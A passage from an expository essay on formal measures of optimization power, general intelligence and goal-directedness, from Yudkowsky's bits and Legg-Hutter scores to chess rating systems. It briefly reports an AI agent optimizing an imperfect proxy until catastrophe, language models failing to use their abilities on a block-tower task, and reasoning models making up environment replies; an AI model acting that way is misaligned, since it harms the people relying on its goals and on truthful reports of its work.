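He found the absolute value ad hoc and noticed that the formula divides by zero when expected utility is zero. The deeper problem is that the result depends on where someone sets zero on the utility scale. Suppose expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 a year, so the power is 0.1. If that power stays constant, expected utility will be 27.2 after ten years, a gain of 17.2. Adding 90 to every utility doesn't change what the process prefers, but expected utility is then 100, the power is 0.01, and the forecast gain over ten years is 10.5.

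Altair had anticipated this objection, arguing that something with no resources can't do anything and that this is perhaps a natural zero for any optimizer. He also thought it would be odd to assign a million units of utility to stubbing a toe and a million and two thousand to getting a car. A commenter answered that when people call a stubbed toe bad, they mean it is a change for the worse, which doesn't fix a zero for the whole scale. The commenter also thought Altair had confused present utility with the resources for raising it later. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive. Altair has since argued for going back to preference orderings.

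MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the bits. Their formula asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with every utility counted upwards from the worst outcome:

bits = −log₂ (expected utility from outcomes at least this good / total expected utility)

In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0 bits, because it and the best outcome together account for the whole total. The even gamble therefore averages 0.40 bits and still scores higher than the middle outcome, which is the mistake the formula was meant to correct.

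It is also sensitive to outcomes that can't happen. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero puts the other three 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the worst. The best outcome's share shrinks to about a third, and its score nearly doubles to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily small, but under their formula the score rises. The worse the impossible outcome, the closer the score comes to Yudkowsky's original bits, because the differences in utility among the other three become negligible.

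John Wentworth's version, from 2021, gets the order right. He pictures optimization as pushing the world towards states that have short descriptions in some chosen code. With a code that assumes there is probably a house on the site, piles of lumber take more bits to describe than a finished house does, so building the house shortens the description. Any utility function *u* can supply the code by giving each outcome *x* the probability

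*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / (sum of 2^*u* over all outcomes)

and a description of −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. The middle outcome for certain takes 1.64 bits and the even gamble takes 2.64 on average, so the middle outcome wins by one bit. But one is also the gap in expected utility, and this is no coincidence, since the length of the description always equals a constant minus the utility. If someone doubles every utility, the gap becomes two bits, although the preferences haven't changed. Wentworth knew that each utility function has a whole family of codes. His aim was to connect utility with information theory, and for that purpose the choice of unit does no harm.

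### Six requirements

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a good measure should do. Its inputs are the baseline distribution, the utility function and the *achieved distribution*, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes when the process acts. They asked for six things:

1. Small changes in any input should change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number should leave the score alone.
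3. So should adding the same number to all of them.
4. If expected utility is the same as on the baseline, the score should be zero.
5. Higher expected utility should always mean a higher score.
6. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the score should be the average of the two actions' scores, and likewise for unequal odds.

Yudkowsky's bits meet the second, third and sixth requirements. Altair's formula, adapted to compare two distributions, fails only the third. Later work still requires that the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale make no difference. One example is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which is about how far a system's behaviour fits a given goal.

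They also had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, as Shannon's measure of information did for probabilities. They showed that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it is expected utility, with some choice of zero and unit. So the first six are compatible, but satisfying them seems to rule out the seventh. The exception is a process that is indifferent between all outcomes, for which the first two requirements conflict.

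### Why the result holds

The proof relies mostly on the sixth requirement. Any achieved distribution is a probabilistic mixture of guaranteed outcomes, so under this requirement its score must be the weighted average of the scores for those outcomes. Once the baseline and the utilities are fixed, a list of numbers, one per outcome, therefore determines the measure.

The fifth requirement links that list of scores to the utilities. In the example, getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3, and so does a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. The two must have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, it would still score higher after its odds shifted very slightly towards the worst outcome, even though its expected utility would then be lower than the middle outcome's. So the middle outcome's score lies three quarters of the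 way from the worst outcome's score to the best's, just as its utility does. The same reasoning applies to every outcome between the worst and the best, so the scores are the utilities with a different zero and unit.

Requirement four puts the zero at the baseline's expected utility, 2.33 in the example, which leaves only the unit to choose. The unit can't depend on the arbitrary scale of the utilities, so it has to come from the problem itself. One choice is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which gives the middle outcome +0.17 and the even gamble −0.08. Another is the standard deviation of utility on the baseline, which gives +0.39 and −0.20, provided that the baseline gives every outcome a nonzero probability. Mennen suggested a unit of this kind in 2012, in reply to another reader of Altair's post. With either unit, the middle outcome is twice as far above the baseline as the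 gamble is below it.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think a unit that depends on the baseline and the utilities in some subtle way might still be interesting, though they consider the result moderately strong evidence against it. The alternative is to give up one of the requirements. One commenter questioned the fifth, asking why, for someone who wants income, robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimization than taking a menial job that brings in more money. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. The commenter wanted to measure how hard a result is to achieve, but Armstrong had complained that bits measure this.

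### The least change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up the sixth requirement. It starts by quantifying how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of what anyone wants. An action's score is the size of the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. An action that rearranges everything therefore scores low if a small adjustment would have done as well.

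To measure disturbance, the proposal uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a baseline *p* and a changed distribution *p′*, it is

D(*p* ‖ *p′*) = sum over outcomes of *p*(*x*) · log₂ (*p*(*x*) / *p′*(*x*))

If outcomes follow *p*, a forecaster who states *p′* receives an average penalty under the logarithmic score that is D bits higher than that of a forecaster who states *p*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them can change its value.

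Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely at baseline, and a process raises the chance of the good one to 90%. The divergence is ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits. The table compares this with the divergence in the opposite direction and with Yudkowsky's average.

| Chance of the good outcome | Garrabrant's score | Opposite direction | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
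| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 |

A guaranteed good outcome scores infinity because the baseline gives the bad outcome a 50% chance, and a forecaster who called the bad outcome impossible would face an infinite penalty if it happened. Any process that is certain to achieve its best outcome gets the same infinite score, however easy the task, unless the baseline was also certain to achieve it.

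The example with three outcomes shows that the measure does not count wasted changes in probability. Reaching the middle outcome for certain gives an expected utility of 3. The smallest change from equal chances that gives the same expected utility lowers the worst outcome's chance to 1/6, leaves the middle outcome's at 1/3 and raises the best outcome's to 1/2. The score is the size of that change, which is only 0.14 bits.

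For actions that lower expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a negative part, the smallest change to the achieved distribution that would restore the baseline's expected utility. They state that the combined measure meets the first five requirements, but it fails the fifth for these actions. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.02. A gamble with a 33% chance of the worst outcome and a 67% chance of the middle one has a higher expected utility, 2.01, but a lower score, −0.04. In a footnote, they describe a variant that uses the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as badly as the action. This variant can avoid the problem because the size of that change depends only on expected utility.

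Giving up the sixth requirement also creates a problem for anyone with a track record. Mixing the 90% process half and half with the baseline gives a 70% chance of the good outcome, which scores 0.13 bits, not 0.37, the average of the two separate scores. Because scores don't average, a single result has no score. Someone watching a season of games therefore can't score each game in bits and add up the scores, as Yudkowsky's measure allows.

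### The forecast comes first

Some of these formulas can score a single outcome, but they all need the achieved distribution, or at least its expected utility, to score an action that could have several outcomes. Nobody has observed that distribution for a future case, so a forecaster must estimate it before calculating the score. The same track record can therefore give different scores, depending only on the forecast. For example, the chess player has won all twenty of her games against club players. With an even chance of winning or losing as the baseline, Garrabrant's measure gives her infinite power if the forecaster takes her record to mean a 100% chance of winning the next game. The textbook model puts the chance at 21/22, which gives her 1.26 bits.

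If somebody else calculates the score and gives Sam only the result, he can sometimes work backwards to the probabilities. With two outcomes and an even baseline, a score of 0.74 bits means a 90% chance. With three outcomes he can recover less. In the example, he can work out from a score of 0.14 that expected utility is 3, but that could come from a certain middle outcome, or from a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst. Whether there are two outcomes or three, he benefits from the estimate used to calculate the score, and a fair test would give Ruth that estimate too.

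Two papers reverse the calculation, taking power as the input and producing a distribution as the output. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a target, a starting distribution and a number *k* for optimizing power. When *k* is zero, the distribution doesn't change, and as *k* grows without limit, probability concentrates on the outcomes that rank highest by the target. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a similar parameter called optimization pressure controls how far an agent's policy can move from a baseline. The agent pursues an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. Moderate pressure can improve results on the real goal, but enough capability leads to catastrophe, so even a correct figure for power may predict success only on the stand-in.

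*k* can't be used to predict anything until someone chooses a rule for turning it into probabilities. One rule that fits the description multiplies each baseline probability by 2 to the power of *k* times the utility, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Another takes the best of 2^*k* random tries. If *k* is 1 and three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the first rule gives the best outcome a 64% chance and the second gives it 56%. The first rule also depends on the unit of utility, as Wentworth's bits do, and doubling the utilities raises the best outcome's chance to 80%. But once forecasters have settled on a rule and a unit, they could fit *k* to the black box's aeroplanes and wind turbines and use the same *k* for the car. That would be a real prediction, and it would fail if the box were much better at some machines than at others.

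## Measures of general ability and of goal-directedness

Fitting one value of *k* to aeroplanes, turbines and cars assumes that the box is about equally good at all three. Before he objected in 2008 that a tiny target can be easy to hit, Shane Legg had proposed a measure that doesn't need this assumption. He and Marcus Hutter, another theorist of machine intelligence, defined it as an imaginary agent's average result across every task that a computer could set.

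### An average over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward. Chess, for example, can be an environment that rewards wins. The agent always tries to collect reward, but different environments reward different things, so the framework covers many kinds of goals.

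The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The score is a weighted total of the agent's expected rewards across environments, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

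Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight partly because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. They also wanted to credit agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. The expected answer to a test question that lists 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. Simplicity is not the same as easiness, because an enormously complicated environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

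Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that remembers which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since it can get some reward in almost every environment. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build.

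### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the programming language, which theorists call the *reference machine*. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Even a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million, although Legg and Hutter found this limit reassuring.

Suppose there are just three tasks. In one language their shortest programs take 1, 3 and 5 bits, and in another they take 5, 3 and 1.

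| Task | Weight, first language | Weight, second language | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Z | 1/32 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first language A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.39. In the second, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.63.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that a language can favour any chosen environment almost completely. In its construction, the program for that environment is the single digit 1, and every other working program starts with a long row of zeros. With 20 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than a millionth, so an agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in the chosen one. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue comes close to the highest possible score.

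Hutter himself later helped show how much the choice of language matters. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score in a given language. They constructed a language in which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some fixed routine will end all reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that this belief is false. This AIXI's score in a different language can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also showed that in some language, doing nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

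These languages are contrived, and the obvious defence is to allow only natural ones. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations to and from a standard language, but somebody still has to choose the standard. They also point out that the problem is worse for agents than for forecasters. A bad choice of language leads a forecaster to make only a limited number of mistakes, because new data correct its predictions, whereas an agent gets no data about an action it never tries.

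Others doubt that simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and making good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of simplicity to weight those environments. Hibbard observed that shorter programs are preferable as answers to a problem, but the programs being weighted here are the problems themselves. Longer programs pose harder problems, so arguably they should count for more.

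Yet dropping the preference for simplicity can make the measure useless. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives 0. Because the state never recurs, the agent cannot work out from what it has seen which of the two it is in. Hibbard argued that the physical universe never repeats a state either, but that people still learn because new situations resemble old ones. If all his environments were equally likely, past rewards would be no guide to future ones, so neither Ruth's record nor Sam's label would be useful.

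A universal intelligence score is a track record over an idealised list of tasks. It predicts the average result on new tasks if those tasks turn up about as often as the weights imply. In the example, if someone draws tasks in proportion to the first language's weights, A should average 0.76 and B 0.60. With the second language's weights, A should average 0.12 and B 0.96. A forecaster who has the six separate rewards can make both predictions, but one who has only the first pair of scores can't predict the second pair. Benchmark scores for AI systems have the same limitation, since they are averages over much shorter lists.

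### A goal or a mechanism

Legg later worked on a question closer to the one that divides Ruth and Sam. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg asked when it is better to describe a system by its goal than by its mechanism. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished predicting something by its physics from predicting it as if it had beliefs and desires.

Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heats when the room is too cold" and "tries to keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that suggests moves in the go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but it is much quicker to say that it is trying to win than to list its millions of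 numerical settings.

Orseau and colleagues compare two sets of models. The *device* models predict each move from what the system is facing and its previous move. The *agent* models suppose a goal, work out the best moves for reaching it, and assume that the system makes one of those moves with some fixed but unknown probability. Averaging over each set gives two forecasters. If the two are equally credible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

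P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* and *D* are the probabilities that the agent models and the device models gave to the behaviour.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The table gives their results, converted to bits.

| Path | Penalty, device models | Penalty, agent models | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
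| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

These penalties measure real forecasts. The penalty for a whole path equals the sum of the penalties for predicting each move from the ones before it, so neither forecaster benefits from hindsight. On the way to the magenta balloon, the forecaster who considered goals finished about 10 bits ahead of the one who looked only for habits, with the same record to learn from. (The last row means little. Guessing each of the four directions with probability 1/4 would have cost 200 bits, so both forecasters did worse than a guess.)

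The outcome depends on which agent models and device models are allowed. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agent models with a fixed goal had a penalty of 133 bits, compared with 93 for the device models. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent models' penalty fell to 44 bits.

Ruth could also add planning to her own models. A mechanical description can contain a complete planner, so a device model can predict anything an agent model can. Its description is longer by at most the length of the program that turns goals into actions, and this difference matters less as the record grows. Kumar could therefore say that a goal is just part of "some model that fits". The experiment shows that models with goals are worth including, especially when the record is short.

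### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, who had helped to draw up the six requirements for a measure of optimization, took up Dennett's idea with three colleagues in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is the number of bits that a supposed goal saves in predicting what a system does, compared with guessing at random. (They use natural logarithms, but the figures for the mouse below are in bits.)

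Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at the left end or the right end, with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision and a goal to test. Here the decision is which way to go, and the goal gives the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every possible level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, each action's probability is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is zero for a mouse that moves at random and grows as the mouse becomes more reliable.
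3. Find the β that best predicts the mouse. It is about 0.69, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese and an average penalty of 0.72 bits.
4. Subtract this from the penalty for guessing at random, which is one bit. The mouse's score is 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score one bit. A mouse that always turned right would be perfectly predictable but would score zero for this goal, because it would find the cheese only half the time.

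Comparing with random guessing limits what the score can show. Ruth can see from the record that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so her penalty is also 0.72 bits. The 0.28 bits measure how much knowing the goal helps someone who knows nothing else about the mouse. Orseau and colleagues set a harder test because their device models learn from the record.

A goal can still help Ruth predict the mouse's turns at junctions she has no record of. Suppose the mouse is moved to a maze with a hundred new junctions. If Ruth has recorded only how often it turned left or right at each old junction, she has to guess 50% at every new one. Predicting that it will turn towards the cheese with 80% probability would save her 0.28 bits per junction, if the mouse is as reliable in the maze as it was in the corridor.

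If the goal is unknown, the method searches many utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The search has to exclude utility functions defined on the system's own actions, because otherwise any system that behaves in a fixed way would get the maximum score from a function that rewards exactly what it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

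They tested both versions in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. In one experiment, they extended the goal from one square to four and scored the best possible policy for each goal size. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best goal that a neural network could find stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and reaching those squares is a narrower goal that also fits its behaviour.

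In the other experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. When it did so a tenth of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the true goal but 26.1 for the best goal the network found, so a false goal predicted its behaviour much better than the true one. A likely reason is that the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as in the open.

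MacDermott and colleagues list several limits. The calculation requires access to the environment to try out other policies, and it may be impractical for large systems. The score also depends on what people choose to measure. If the mouse is after water and nobody records the water, it may seem to have no goal. The most serious limit for forecasting is that a goal may predict behaviour well in observed situations but fail in new ones. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ at the first step, because they then spend their time in different places.

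### Disturbing the system on purpose

One way to see how a system handles new situations is to create them by disturbing it. In 2020 Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, defined an *optimizing system* as one that moves towards a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, and still does so if something pushes it off course on the way. Yudkowsky's bits measure how improbable the final state is, but not whether the system would still get there after a disturbance.

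A billiard table fails the test because the balls stop in different places if someone moves them mid-shot. Of the two drivers heading for the airport, the one with the list of turns also fails, while the one who knows the city passes.

A ball rolling into a valley also meets the definition. One reviewer noted that mathematicians already call such a target set an *attractor*. The reviewer also complained that the definition covers pandemics and runaway global warming but leaves out learning, which lets an agent cope with an unfamiliar environment. Another reader pointed out that a program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step. The program seems to be optimizing, but it doesn't move gradually toward the target, so there is no movement to disturb.

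Results after disturbances are an especially useful kind of track record for forecasters. If a driver has got past ten different road closures, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance that the driver will get past the next one. That forecast applies only to closures like the first ten, not to a flood that covers every bridge in the city.

### Language models that stop measuring

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate what a system can do from how far it uses those abilities for the goal it has been given. A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. Their score is

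(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

The goal-directedness score is 1 for a system that makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, chosen from up to five that were each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but with a typical error of 10% each time, so careful work meant taking several readings. The researchers also tested its measuring separately by giving it single blocks and asking only for their heights. They then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the full task.

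With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough that its towers should average 17.2 centimetres, but they average 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or about 0.68.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Three other tasks were to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to build them despite distractions, and to do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights beforehand. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

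Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only part of the job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then continued without taking more. The researchers found that the longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

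Forecasts of the towers based on the models' records on the separate parts would have been too optimistic for most models. The score shows by how much, and it seems to carry over between tasks to some extent, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four. They also ranked similarly when the researchers measured how persistently the models rebuilt a falling tower. So a low score on one task was a reason to lower the forecast for another, which the records on the parts alone didn't provide.

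This is encouraging for Sam, but the score also comes from a track record, and Ruth could use it just as well. All the tasks used blocks and several shared the same parts, so some agreement was likely. The researchers would want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating goal-directedness as an established trait with predictive power. The models they tested are several generations old. They left out models designed to reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

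### Finding the goal

The prompt in the block tasks stated the goal, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A model that measures each block only once may be failing to use its abilities, or it may be using them fully to balance building a tall tower against giving a short answer.

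Hanson's worry that any behaviour might fit some goal applies here. Yudkowsky's appeal to stable preferences rules out goals that change from moment to moment, but a preference for some balance of height and brevity could be as stable as a preference for height alone.

Two goals can also be hard to tell apart because one is a step towards the other. Suppose a driver takes a visitor to the railway station, where a train leaves for the airport. Unless the trains were cancelled, the driver would make the same trip whether the goal was to get the visitor to the station or to the airport. If the driver can affect whether the visitor reaches the airport only by affecting whether the visitor reaches the station, MacDermott and colleagues' measure always scores the station goal at least as high as the airport goal.

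A reader of *Optimization* asked whether an AI system could discover what people want by looking for a simple utility function that explains their behaviour. The reader had once thought it could, but later came to believe it would need some hints. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a formal argument that such hints are necessary.

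They divide an explanation of behaviour into a *reward function*, which is what a person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's mistakes. Suppose a father loses nearly every chess game against his daughter. He may be trying to win but playing badly, or he may want her to win and be losing on purpose. We can't tell which from the games alone, because his moves depend on both what he wants and how he plans.

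For any behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three odd explanations that fit it perfectly. In the first, the father wants nothing, and his planner produces the same moves whatever he wants. In the second, he wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and plans perfectly. In the third, he wants to avoid making those moves, and his planner always chooses the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite goal and a planner that always works against that goal.

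Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no full explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three odd explanations are barely longer than that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation probably has to be longer because it must specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror image of the realistic explanation is a problem in any case, since reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length.

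The result is less of a problem for forecasting than it may seem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. All the explanations therefore predict the same actions. Simplicity can still be a good guide to behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a driver's turns may well contain a map and a destination, but its shortness doesn't show which part of the program is the goal.

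The choice of explanation matters when the planner changes. Suppose a coach teaches the father to avoid blunders. He will start beating his daughter if he wanted to win, but will keep losing if he wanted her to win. Real observers also see only some of what a person does. If they have only watched the father play his daughter, the two explanations also lead to different predictions about his first game against a stranger.

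To choose between them, an observer has to assume something that the behaviour can't show, such as that people fail to get what they want more often than they cleverly avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and think people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't include such an assumption. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score one bit for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always reached it. They mention that putting a minus sign on the score when results are worse than chance would distinguish the two mice, but the sign only shows whether the behaviour serves the goal that someone chose to test.

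Any estimate of optimization power depends on the same choice of goal. The father is either a weak optimizer for winning or a strong one for losing, and Sam has to decide which before he can use the word "strong" to forecast the games after the coaching.

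## Does knowing how results are produced improve forecasts?

Kumar was content to forecast a chess game from the players' Elo ratings and a few facts about the conditions. Chess suits his case well because the task is familiar, strong players have records of hundreds of games, and people who wanted better ratings have spent years looking for information that would improve on the results alone.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

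The Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, *E*, which is 0.76 for a 200-point lead. After the game, the player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. *K* is a constant, often 20.

Suppose a player rated 2000 meets someone rated 1800. With *K* at 20, a win adds 4.8 points and a loss subtracts 15.2. Three wins and a loss against such opponents leave the rating almost unchanged, and so do one win and one loss against opponents rated 2000. Because the rating compresses the record into one number, someone who sees only the rating can't tell which happened and will make the same forecast for the next game either way.

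The formula also makes an assumption about how results depend on strength, which game results can disprove. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes an example in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023). The statistician Jeff Sonas found that actual scores had drifted away from the formula's predictions since 2008, mostly in games with at least one player rated under 2000. By 2021–2023, some of the gaps had reached 15 percentage points. Sonas proposed compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. This would shrink a 200-point lead between two players in the old range to 120 points and lower the higher-rated player's expected score from 0.76 to 0.67.

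### Better use of the same games

In 2010 Kaggle, a website that hosts forecasting contests, ran a contest to predict chess results more accurately than the Elo rating system. Entrants received the results of roughly 65,000 games between some 8,000 players and had to predict the results of about 8,000 more from the following five months. Yannis Sismanis describes the winning system in *How I won the "Chess Ratings - Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (2010). It gives each player one rating, as Elo does, and uses only who played whom, when, with which colour and with what result.

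The system chooses all the ratings together to make this total as small as possible:

sum over games of *w* · (predicted − actual)² + 0.77 · sum over players of (rating − opponents' average)²

The weight *w* makes recent games count for more. A game halfway through the 100 months counts a quarter as much as one in the last month. The other sum pulls each player's rating towards the average rating of that player's opponents. Tournaments mostly bring together players of similar strength, so the opponents' ratings are evidence of how good a player is, even without the results. This resembles Whitney's method of setting insurance rates, with a player's opponents in place of the other machine shops. The system also gives White a bonus of about 35 points, which makes White's expected score 0.55 against an equally rated opponent.

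Sismanis thought the greatest danger was reading too much into too few games. During the contest, entrants could see their scores on a fifth of the hidden games, and many of the entries that led on that fifth did much worse on the rest. Sismanis decided against giving each player separate ratings for White and Black, even though some players might have a larger than usual advantage with White, because each extra number to estimate is another chance to mistake luck for skill.

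*Support vector comparison machines* (2014) also reports more accurate predictions than Elo's, on 1.8 million games from 1999 to 2009. Its system uses 16 numbers per player, including an Elo score, how often the player wins or loses against the odds, and the strength of past opponents. Both systems improved on Elo by using parts of the record that a rating leaves out. Neither required information about how players choose their moves, which is what Kumar would expect.

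### Ratings from the moves

A chess player can play badly and still gain rating points if the opponent plays worse. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) tried to measure skill from the moves themselves. They had a strong chess program evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, then modelled how likely players of a given strength were to choose each one.

Their model describes a player with two numbers, a sensitivity *s* and a consistency *c*. If a move is worse than the best one by an amount δ, it gets the value

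*y* = e^(−(δ/*s*)^*c*)

and its probability is the best move's probability raised to the power 1/*y*. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. (δ is in pawns, scaled down when one side is far ahead.) Suppose an even position offers only two moves, one of them a pawn worse than the other. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted, a player rated 2700 chooses the worse move about 10% of the time and a player rated 1600 about 21% of the time.

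Regan and Haworth fitted their model to games between players of nearly equal rating. In games from 2006–2009, players rated 2700 chose the chess program's top-ranked move 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% for players rated 2200 and 42.9% for those rated 1600. Move quality therefore rises with Elo rating. This doesn't show that move quality forecasts results better than Elo rating does, which Regan and Haworth didn't test.

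Knowing how results are produced might improve forecasts because it provides more data. A professional chess player may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain about 1,500 important decisions (Regan 2012). If each decision is informative, a player's moves should reveal their strength sooner than their results do.

Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, tested this on the world chess champions. He used Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, to evaluate over two million positions from 26,000 of their games. From these evaluations he estimated how often each champion made mistakes of various sizes, then calculated the chances of a win, draw or loss between any two of them. According to *When artificial intelligence evaluates chess champions*, from the French research agency CNRS, these chances matched the results of their actual games more closely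 than Elo's predictions did. Chess Programming Wiki says only that they were "at least as good". Alliot's models drew on all the champions' games, apparently including those whose results he was checking, so he was not forecasting unseen games. In CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017), Alliot says the method still needs many checks.

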